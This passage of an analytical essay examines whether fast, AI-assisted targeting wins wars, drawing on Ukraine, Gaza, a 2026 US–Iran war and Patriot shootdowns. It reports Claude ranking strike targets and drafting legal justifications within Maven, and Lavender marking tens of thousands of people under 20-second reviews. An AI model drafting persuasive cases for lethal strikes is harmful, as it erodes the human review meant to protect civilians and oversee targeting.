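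The Russian advance stalled when Ukraine had a fast kill chain, but by then Ukraine also had many more drones and the Russian army could not replace its losses. An advocate of speed could plausibly answer that losses take months to add up, so a faster kill chain in 2025 might not stop an army until 2026. The dates alone cannot rule this out.

### Attrition, or a decisive defense

Skeptics see the war in Ukraine as a familiar war of attrition, in which each side tries to destroy people and equipment faster than the other can replace them. Biddle argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that tank losses in Ukraine were not unusual by the standards of the world wars, and that attacks succeeded against thin defenses and failed against deep ones, as his theory of force employment predicts. Franz-Stefan Gady and Kofman wrote in *Making Attrition Work* (2024) that Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed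 partly because its brigades could rarely coordinate more than a few companies at once. Finding targets faster would not have improved that coordination.

Biddle was writing when artillery still caused most of the casualties. By late 2025, vehicles within 15 kilometers of the front could move only with difficulty or not at all, according to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*. That is a bigger change than he expected. Russian infantry now slips between Ukrainian positions in small groups, somewhat as German troops did in 1918, which is closer to what he would expect. Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, says these infiltrators advance slowly, and only where Russia can keep sending more of them, and that Russia's main forces cannot follow quickly.

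Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, ask why fast, data-driven targeting has neither broken Russia's defenses nor made Hamas surrender. They suspect that armies come to value efficient targeting for its own sake and stop asking whether it is winning the war.

That is the wrong test for Ukraine, because a country under invasion can achieve a great deal without collapsing the enemy's defenses. *Ukraine has changed the math of the war* describes Ukraine's aim as keeping Russia from winning and making it drop its most extreme demands. According to Re: Russia, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander in chief, argues that drones now spot any force gathering for an attack, making breakthroughs virtually impossible. The zone they watch is up to 20 kilometers wide. Kofman cautions that control of this zone is conditional. But if drones can prevent massed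 attacks, they have had a decisive effect even though the front hardly moves.

Speed explains only part of that. A vehicle column moving at 20 kilometers an hour needs 45 minutes to cross 15 kilometers of watched ground, so even the old 20-minute kill chain could have caught it. A soldier running between two patches of trees may be out of sight within a minute or two. Fast strikes therefore matter more now that Russia attacks in small groups, which it adopted because its losses in larger attacks had become too high.

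Many of Ukraine's supporters see speed and attrition as compatible explanations. RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) sums up the country's strategy as killing more Russian soldiers, faster. Fedorov's war plan aimed to kill 200 Russians for each square kilometer they took and to eliminate at least 50,000 a month. The RAND commentary suggests that such losses could break Russia's will and cites 1918 as a precedent, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

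Russia's strategy is similar. Hamel (2026), in *Russia’s Attritional Theory of Victory in Ukraine*, argues that Moscow wants to exhaust Ukraine and split its Western backers. In early December 2026, Russian missiles and drones hit the bridges over the Dnipro in Kyiv and cut the city in two for several hours. A fast kill chain at the front does nothing to stop such attacks or to help either government judge how much more the other will endure.

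### What AI guidance has done to hit rates

Software that helps drones hit their targets may have mattered more than software that helps people make decisions. Many of Ukraine's attack drones are small "first-person-view" (FPV) models. A pilot steers each one using its onboard camera until it crashes into the target and explodes. Jamming or hills can cut the pilot's radio link to the drone, and the signal can lag by two or three seconds.

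Frontline operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (early 2025) said that FPV drone missions usually succeeded only 10 to 15 percent of the time, or 30 to 50 percent with skilled pilots. With AI terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target and software steers the final approach, even if the link fails. The paper puts the success rate with this guidance at 70 to 80 percent.

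A crew needs an average of about eight drones per hit when 12 percent of them hit, and 1.3 when 75 percent do, which fits the paper's estimate that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. A brigade with 1,000 drones could expect about 120 hits without the software and 750 with it. No plausible saving in approval time would give a brigade that is short of drones as many extra hits.

The real gain is probably smaller. Kirichenko (2025) reports a rise from 30–50 percent to about 80 percent, which is closer to a doubling. Andreasen found that experienced pilots often prefer to fly the final approach by hand because they destroy more targets. Both could be right, because the software usually gets a drone to some part of a tank, while a good pilot can aim for the weakest part. Novices would therefore gain more from the software than experts.

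The technology also took time to mature. Both sides struggled with it in 2024 and early 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In one video, a Russian drone locked onto an armored vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range ones. A Russian Telegram channel credits the Hornet, a newer Ukrainian model, with a success rate above 80 percent, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. A Russian source has little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian drone's performance, though it may want to alarm its own side into responding.

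Terminal guidance lets a machine act without further approval, but only for the last stretch of flight, after a person has picked the target. It resists jamming and steadies the aim, so it would help against a parked howitzer even if the officer took an hour to decide. The evidence on fuller autonomy is inconsistent. *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

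### Adaptation

Against jamming, the speed of adaptation can matter more than the speed of decisions. Suppose a faster kill chain raises the chance that a target is still there from 50 to 90 percent. If new Russian jammers then cut the chance of a hit from 50 to 10 percent, the overall chance of success falls from 25 to 9 percent, so the crew destroys about a third as much despite deciding faster.

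Ukraine responded partly by controlling some drones through a thin fiber-optic cable instead of by radio. The cable trails behind the drone and can't be jammed. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 percent.

The American company Skydio took longer to adapt. Its X2 drone used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated it in 2022. The company's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine over the next two years and built a model that copes with jamming and can fly without GPS.

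Ukraine's military says battlefield technology now changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. In *Ukraine’s Drone War*, Kasapoglu says he thinks an era of machine-speed warfare is beginning, but he credits Ukraine's success with drones to rapid adaptation and high-volume production. He also warns that the drones depend on Chinese parts, which could limit adaptation and production.

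Adaptation probably explains more of the shifts in this war than decision speed does. Jammers, cables, guidance software and infiltration each changed which attacks could work, while a shorter kill chain mostly helped crews make better use of attacks that already worked. But the two are hard to separate, because Delta is itself an adaptation that developed slowly. Volunteers began experimenting with drones and digital maps in 2014, and much of the army still used paper maps and radios until the 2022 invasion.

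### When both sides get faster

Russia is building its own version of Delta, called Svod, and its drone units already use another set of programs called Glaz/Groza. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) calls this sort of race the "Red Queen effect", after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

If both armies cut their kill chains from 20 minutes to four, neither gains a lead and the front may not move. That stalemate is consistent with speed not mattering, but equally with speed mattering so much that an army that stayed at 20 minutes would have lost.

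Exercises against slower opponents suggest that faster information can give a force an advantage. Ukrainian drone units using Delta devastated NATO formations in simulated attacks in Estonia in 2025. Andreasen describes another exercise, in Germany, in which a platoon-sized Ukrainian element stopped an American armored brigade. The Ukrainians also had years of combat experience and specialized crews, so faster information was only one of their advantages.

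Ukraine's experience disproves the strong claim that a fast kill chain brings a quick victory, but it cannot show how much difference the speed made. Comparing units that adopted the Delta battle-management system early with those that adopted it late might help, but only if the early adopters were not already better units.

### Target generation in Gaza

The war that began with Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 is a better test of a one-sided lead in decision speed, because Hamas had no air force or targeting software comparable to Israel's. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in a 2023 interview that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the May 2021 war, he said, a new system produced 100 in a day, and Israel attacked half of them.

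The system usually goes by the name Habsora, or "the Gospel". It combines intelligence from many sources and recommends buildings and other sites to strike. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, in *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), collected the military's figures for targets struck:

| Campaign | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| **2014 (51 days)** | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
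| **2021 (11 days)** | About 1,500 | 136 |
| **2023 (first 35 days)** | About 15,000 | 429 |

Software was only part of the reason for the rise. Israel had broader aims in 2023 than in the earlier campaigns and accepted much more harm to civilians. But finding targets seems to have been a bottleneck. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 reported that Israel used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days, then relied heavily on AI to find more.

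Abraham's second article, *Lavender* (2024), describes a program of that name that rated people by how likely they were to be militants. Six intelligence officers told him that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. An internal check of a few hundred cases found it right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for everyone marked, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. Officers also said that early in the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

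The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently and follow international law. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of how long the analysts spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

If officers did spend only 20 seconds on each target, the pace of the campaign hardly justifies it. At 430 targets a day, spending ten minutes on each would take about 72 hours of work, which nine officers could do in eight-hour shifts. Proper checks might take much longer or need scarce specialists, but an army that size could have spent far more than 20 seconds per target.

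Israel's stated aims were to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force, free the hostages, and keep Gaza from threatening Israel again. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde cite a comparison that put the destruction by late 2023 at twice that of Hiroshima. Israeli strikes killed many of Hamas's commanders, including its military chief, Mohammed Deif. Its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, died in October 2024 after Israeli ground troops came across him by chance. In January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said American officials believed that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost.

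Israeli troops rescued eight hostages alive, while ceasefire deals freed more than 150. Israel's government argued that military pressure had forced Hamas into those deals, which may be partly true. By the ceasefire of October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 dead, without separating fighters from civilians. Within days of the ceasefire, armed Hamas men were back on the streets in areas Israeli troops had left.

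## The 2026 Iran war

Seven weeks after Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces relied on AI more heavily than in any earlier war and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nine months later, Iran had a new supreme leader, its forces were still hitting tankers near the Strait of Hormuz, and peace talks had stalled.

### From February to December

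The Strait of Hormuz is a 21-mile-wide passage between Iran and Oman that tankers must go through to leave the Persian Gulf. It was open when the war began.

| Date (2026) | Events |
|---|---|
| **28 February** | The United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones across the region and began to block the strait |
| **8 March** | Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader |
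| **19 March** | US aircraft began a campaign against Iranian boats and drones in the strait |
| **8 April** | A two-week ceasefire began |
| **12–13 April** | Talks in Islamabad failed, and the US Navy then blockaded Iran's ports |
| **21 April** | The United States extended the ceasefire indefinitely |
| **17 June** | The two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war |
| **28 June** | After new clashes, both sides agreed to resume the ceasefire |
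| **8 July** | The ceasefire collapsed after Iran attacked three commercial ships. US aircraft struck about 80 targets, and the blockade resumed |
| **24 July** | President Trump paused the bombing around the strait after two weeks |
| **August–September** | Fighting slowed, then flared up again at the end of August |
| **8 October** | Trump ruled out new strikes before the midterm elections |
| **2 November** | Talks through Qatar ended without a breakthrough, and US forces made small strikes on an Iranian island |
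| **3 November** | Trump's party lost control of Congress |
| **4 December** | A US F-16 went down near the strait |

Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reported that the two governments were still exchanging messages through mediators in November. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported a month later that the talks were stalled and both sides were still trading strikes. Six tanker incidents occurred in the three days to 6 December. The American military's preliminary finding was that another US aircraft had brought down the F-16 through "incorrect targeting".

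### What the software did

American officers used the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir, to find targets. The system combined hundreds of intelligence sources and recommended targets in order of priority, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. It also helped officers choose weapons, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

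Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Another program, Lattice, combined sensor data. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government later acknowledged in a lawsuit that it had also used Elon Musk's model Grok for strikes on Iran.

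Ranking targets by importance is more than prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, because importance depends on what a commander is trying to achieve. A draft legal justification may also influence the officer who reviews it, because he receives a finished argument for the strike but has to come up with the argument against it himself.

People still made the formal decisions. Trump decided to go to war and chose its aims. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed the recommendations and, in at least one known case, drew up the coordinates themselves. In July Trump looked at a strike plan for a single day and turned it down. But the time officers spent on each target and the share they rejected are not public, so outsiders can't tell how often reviewers did more than agree with the recommendations.

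Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI now did in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The best-documented gain came in warnings to aircrews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, said intelligence used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach the cockpit and now took two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers 300 kilometers in 20 minutes, so a warning under the old system could arrive long after the crew had flown past the danger. As with Link 16, the gain came from getting information sooner to a person, who still chose what to do.

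### How fast the campaign went

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced strikes on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* compares this with the opening of the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition struck just over 150 targets on its master attack plan in the same amount of time.

Most accounts say that Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign, struck about 13,000 targets, but they date that total differently. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the campaign reached 13,000 after one month. The Washington Institute says more than 13,000 in 38 days, roughly the time from the first strikes to the April ceasefire. It links to a Central Command fact sheet whose file name is dated 1 April, the 33rd day of the war. The two versions are compatible, because a total that had passed 13,000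 by 1 April would still be "more than 13,000" a week later. The average was about 340 targets a day if the count runs to the ceasefire, and nearly 400 if it stops on 1 April.

News reports sometimes describe these figures as numbers of strikes, but Caine and Central Command counted targets. The two counts can differ a lot, because several weapons may hit one target, and one air base may contain dozens of targets if planners count each hangar and radar separately. O'Connor also applies the figures to the joint American and Israeli attack, while the Washington Institute applies them to American forces alone.

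The first day of the war is weaker evidence for the importance of quick decisions than it seems. The United States had spent January and February assembling its largest force in the region since 2003. Air Force Times reported that the software produced hundreds of target coordinates in the first 24 hours, so planners had presumably prepared many of the other targets in advance.

After the first day, the average fell to between 320 and 380 targets a day, about a third of the opening rate, though the software hadn't become slower. Just Security points out that a force can rarely sustain its opening pace because munitions, flights and crews' endurance are limited. If those were the limits in March, faster targeting would mostly have left more targets waiting for aircraft.

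### Results against the aims

*Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Andy Sullivan, Reuters, 2026) recounts that Trump set out many objectives soon after the first strikes, from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon. Just Security also lists Iran's navy and its support for armed groups abroad as targets, and notes that American and Israeli leaders hinted at overthrowing the government. By July the war had become a fight over the Strait of Hormuz, according to Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026).

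| Aim | What the attacks achieved | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| **Missiles and drones** | By about 10 March, Iran was launching roughly 92% fewer of each per day | Iran was still hitting ships and Gulf bases in November |
| **Navy** | American forces sank much of the regular fleet | Drones, mines and small boats still threatened shipping |
| **Nuclear program** | Bombs hit Natanz and other sites | Nobody outside Iran had verified where its enriched uranium was (August) |
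| **Leadership** | The attacks killed Khamenei and many senior officials | His son took over, and the Revolutionary Guard stayed in control |
| **Armed groups abroad** | The blockade cut into the money Iran sends them | The Houthis in Yemen began an offensive in September |
| **The strait (a later aim)** | The US Navy escorted some tankers through | Commercial traffic was about 65% below its prewar level in mid-November |

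The opening attack came close to what Boyd had in mind. Israeli commanders drove their official cars home the night before and returned without them, so that satellite pictures would show a quiet headquarters. Iranian officials kept meeting in person, and the first strikes hit three of these meetings within half a minute.

The shock seems to have confused Iran's command. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized to neighboring countries for Iranian attacks and blamed miscommunication in the ranks, but the attacks continued. Iran had adopted a decentralized strategy before the war, so killing its leaders did not stop its forces from firing.

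Just Security concludes that the opening phase "clearly unfolded inside Iran's OODA loop", but that the United States had no follow-on operation ready to exploit the confusion. In 2003, coalition ground troops were already advancing on Baghdad when air strikes disrupted Saddam's command. In 2026, no comparable force was ready to occupy the Iranian coast or keep the strait open, and the advantage was gone by the time Iran's commanders recovered.

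The campaign used up weapons much faster than factories could replace them. CSIS estimates that the United States fired about 65 percent of its 2,330 Patriot interceptors between February and July. By early August it had reportedly used about 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, and a little under half of its Tomahawk cruise missiles. Restoring the stocks would take four years, according to Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026). Ynet's *'Too much, for too long'* (2026) reported that American commanders warned in August that the war was straining troops and ships and weakening readiness in Europe and Asia.

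In late July, after two weeks of bombing around the strait, Cooper advised the White House to stop. According to the original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), he said the targets of that campaign were mostly exhausted. O'Connor presents this as a statement about targets in Iran generally, but Cooper also said that American forces had never struck 20 percent of the targets designated for Epic Fury, and that finishing them was a possible next step. If the 13,000 targets struck were the other 80 percent, about 3,250 remained.

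Cooper thought the July bombing had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. But Iran carried out at least 12 attacks on tankers between 28 September and 5 October, the most in any week of the war so far. It had either kept more weapons than Cooper realized or replaced those it lost within two months. As early as August, US officials were considering new strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding its radars and missiles, according to Axios' *Trump weighing limited strikes against Iran to curb Hormuz attacks* (2026).

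Cooper saw little left worth hitting near the strait, and Caine had warned in private that a shortage of interceptors could leave American troops and allies exposed. Neither man's advice suggests that slow targeting was holding the campaign back in July.

### Who won?

The administration says the campaign succeeded. Axios' *Trump considers "winding down" Iran war without opening Hormuz Strait* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 March that the United States was close to meeting its objectives and that he might wind the war down with the strait still closed. Cooper later said American forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region.

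The claim is strongest if the objective was to weaken Iran's regular forces. Iran lost most of its conventional fleet and could not keep American aircraft out of its airspace. But "degrading" is a much easier standard to meet than "destroying", and it leaves out the uranium. Turse (2026) wrote in June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. That judgment slightly understates the navy's contribution but is more accurate about the nuclear program.

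In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history*, Maximilian Bremer, a retired Air Force colonel, and Kelly Grieco, both of the Stimson Center, argue that the United States won an air war of destruction but lost a simultaneous air war of disruption. American aircraft controlled the sky above 20,000 feet and hit their targets. Near the surface, Iran flew drones costing tens of thousands of dollars, which made the Strait of Hormuz too dangerous for most ships.

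The threat of Iranian attack had also pushed American carriers, stealth fighters and refueling aircraft back to Israel, Jordan and the Arabian Sea. A Shahed drone flying at about 180 kilometers an hour can cross the strait in 11 minutes. A fighter based in Jordan, about 2,000 kilometers away, takes more than two hours to reach it. If no defender is already nearby, cutting decision time from ten minutes to ten seconds won't save the tanker.

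Bremer and Grieco recommend buying large numbers of cheap drones and interceptors, mobile air defenses, and aircraft that can stay over the water for long periods. Some of these would need to react at machine speed. They fault the United States for having too few of these systems in the right place.

Their explanation of why Iran held out is less convincing. They say that people tolerate acute devastation better than chronic inconvenience, but Iranians suffered the devastation and Americans mostly the inconvenience. The two countries' unequal stakes, which Mack and Pape emphasized, are enough to explain the difference. Bremer and Grieco also wrote in the early summer, when the two governments were negotiating a deal that seemed to favor Iran, but the deal collapsed in July. By mid-October, according to Cooper, the blockade had kept Iran from exporting $25 billion of oil. Neither side had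 what it wanted in December, so it is safer to say that the United States had failed to win the war of disruption than that it had lost.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not prove them right. Cooper's remarks give this some support. Less than two weeks into the war, Cooper praised AI for helping commanders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". John Arquilla's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) similarly calls the war another failure of strategic air power, even with AI's help.

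But the most damaging mistake may have had little to do with speed. According to Just Security, military leaders had foreseen that Iran might close the strait, and political leaders rejected the idea. Maven could not have corrected that error, however quickly it ranked targets. Confidence in a fast victory may have made the warning easier to dismiss, as Feldstein's remark suggests, but nobody has yet published evidence of this.

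### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare reports more than 170 dead. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to this strike and one on a sports complex in another city. It counted 22 dead at the sports complex, which leaves 156 for the school.

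The best-supported explanation for the strike on the school is that officers used old data. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. American forces were striking a neighboring base that had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

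The information about the school was about a decade out of date. Between 2013 and 2016, the building was fenced off from the base, its watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened, according to Just Security. A sports field covered the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. Anyone could see from commercial satellite pictures that the building was no longer military, and the school had had an online presence for years.

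Three people told CNN that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account and says the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If the three are right, this was close to the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode the software's correct warnings.

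Much less is known about AI's role. Maven and Claude helped rank targets, so they may have ranked this one, but there is no official finding on whether they did. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. A language model ranking that list could have given a mislabeled school high priority without having caused the labeling error. It could also have drafted a plausible legal case for attacking the school.

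The Pentagon began its inquiry in March and had not published the findings by 26 November. Members of Congress demanded them in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry was nearly finished and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Until it is released, outsiders can't tell whether a person looked at a recent picture of the building, how long the reviewer had, who dismissed the warnings, or what the software recommended.

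Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A check does look feasible, because the building was a fixed target and the military buildup had lasted weeks. If comparing each of the first day's 1,000 targets with a recent satellite picture took 15 minutes, checking them all would take 250 hours, or one working day for about 31 analysts.

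A slower campaign would not have prevented the strike if nobody had checked the target. NATO approved targets slowly in the 1999 Kosovo war, but an American bomber still hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because targeting databases didn't show the embassy's new location. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up that kind of error if it copies existing practice. He also said militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm. Software could make checking easier by comparing every target with the latest imagery overnight and passing the doubtful ones to a person.

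### What a slower war would have changed

The United States fought fast and didn't get what it wanted, but it might have done worse at a slower pace, so the outcome doesn't show that speed was useless.

The attack on Iran's leaders depended on timing. If the first bomb had fallen an hour before the others, officials in the other meetings would have scattered. But planners had worked out the timing in advance, so the attack required simultaneous strikes more than rapid decisions.

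Speed probably also reduced the damage Iran could do. One analyst estimated that Iran's daily missile launches fell from 480 on the first day to 40 by about 10 March, and its drone launches from 720 to 60. Iran may have been partly saving weapons, since an Iranian commander said on 10 March that his forces were now firing only missiles with heavy warheads. But launchers destroyed early could not fire later, so a slower campaign would have exposed bases and cities to more attacks and used up interceptors even sooner.

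An advocate of speed could go further and argue that the campaign was too slow. The first ceasefire came after 38 days, when a fifth of the targets had not been hit. At 340 a day, American forces would have needed about ten more days to hit the remaining 3,250, and a force that had moved a quarter faster might have finished in time. Political support for a war often ends before all the targets have been hit, so a faster force can hit more of them before it has to stop.

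Finishing the list probably would not have opened the strait. Iran only had to keep enough drones, mines and missiles to deter shipowners and insurers, not enough to block every ship. Just Security notes that these weapons are cheap, easy to scatter and fairly quick to replace. If Iran had 2,000 suitable drones and American forces destroyed 95 percent of them, the remaining 100 would be enough to hit a tanker every day for three months.

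A slower start might have helped diplomacy. A Just Security article argues that killing Khamenei on the first night used up the greatest American threat before bargaining began and showed his successors that their survival was at stake. Striking missile sites first could have kept that threat in reserve, but it would also have warned Iran's leaders to hide. The same article criticizes the later pattern of strikes and pauses for giving Iran time to recover.

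The United States had more time for the decision to go to war than for any other. It chose the date, and waiting another month to prepare escorts, minesweepers and cheap interceptors for the strait would not have led to its defeat. The delay might have meant losing the chance to catch so many Iranian leaders together.

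## What the evidence implies for the authority given to AI

The argument for giving AI wider authority has four steps: speed decides outcomes, human approval is the main delay, delegating decisions to AI removes that delay, and rivals will delegate anyway. Speed has decided some engagements but has rarely decided a war on its own. Armed forces still have to win engagements, though, and in a few of them a person is too slow.

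### When a person is too slow

Many warships carry Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that is the last defense against incoming missiles. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts its range at a couple of miles and the speed of supersonic anti-ship missiles at half a mile to a mile per second. At those speeds, a missile would hit the ship roughly two to four seconds after coming within range. A sailor who needed five seconds to read a screen and press a button would be too late to stop it.

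Phalanx therefore automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages missiles, then assesses whether it has destroyed them, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Sea Sparrow missiles protect ships a little farther out and take 6 to 25 seconds to reach targets 1.5 to 6.5 kilometers away. Their crew is there only to intervene in an automatic process, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001).

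People still make the important choices, but they make them before the attack. Engineers define which speeds and flight paths count as a threat, and officers decide when to switch the gun to automatic. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons set out a similar arrangement. It allowed a weapon under human supervision to choose its own targets, except people, to protect a crewed ship or base from very sudden or very numerous attacks.

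That directive sets out when a weapon needs extra review, but it neither bans nor approves any type of weapon, according to the legal website Lawfare. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that its first major revision came in 2023. CSIS reports that President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, due within 90 days, with yearly reviews after that. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

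The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons does not cover autonomous cyber tools. Speed matters in cyber operations too, but more for some tasks than others. According to The Cipher Brief, attackers in 2026 were exploiting new software flaws about a day after disclosure. That still leaves time for a person to read a fix before installing it.

The Cipher Brief defended automatic repairs partly because people can undo them. Staff can reconnect one suspicious computer that software has cut off from a network, but a change made to every computer at once is harder to undo. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. A network's owner could sensibly let software isolate single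 machines without approval but require a staged test before it changes them all.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of working with the system as an Army psychologist. An engineer told him that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower airspace, where many more friendly aircraft could be mistaken for missiles. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it couldn't handle ambiguous cases reliably.

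Crews used it against ballistic missiles from 1991 onward because those engagements are too short and complicated for a person to control each step. The Al Hussein, the modified Scud that Iraq fired in 1991, flew for six or seven minutes, and Iraq's shorter-range Al Samoud flew for three or four, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

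In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The software's classification criteria covered radar-homing missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe identification equipment had failed without the aircrew knowing, and the battery's main communications gear was still on its way from the United States. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

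A person approved that shot, but the approval did little good. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

An unintended launch destroyed an American F/A-18 in April. After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile where the interceptor was heading, and it hit the F/A-18.

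In his 2007 report, Hawley calculated Patriot's error rate as 18 percent of its 11 engagements. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. Because there were only nine enemy missiles among all those flights, friendly aircraft could make up a large share of Patriot's targets even if its software almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile. If the enemy fired 1,000 missiles during 1,000 friendly flights, the same error rate per flight would produce a wrong engagement in only about one raid in 20. The Defense Science Board likewise concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions of 2003, and it recommended giving operators more control.

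The right balance also depends on how many people a missile would kill if the crew didn't stop it. The MIT slides compare thousands of possible deaths from failing to fire with fewer than ten from hitting a friendly aircraft. If stopping a missile saves 1,000 people and a wrong shot kills ten, then by the rule from the convoy example, the crew should fire at anything with more than about a 1 percent chance of being a missile. That might be right for a chemical warhead heading toward a city. But the Tornado looked like a missile aimed at the battery's own radar, which would have threatened far fewer people.

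*Machine Failing* (2024) offers another explanation for these shootdowns and the *Vincennes* disaster, namely flaws in how militaries buy and develop software. Hawley's evidence also supports this explanation, since operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and later software upgrades did not fully fix the problem.

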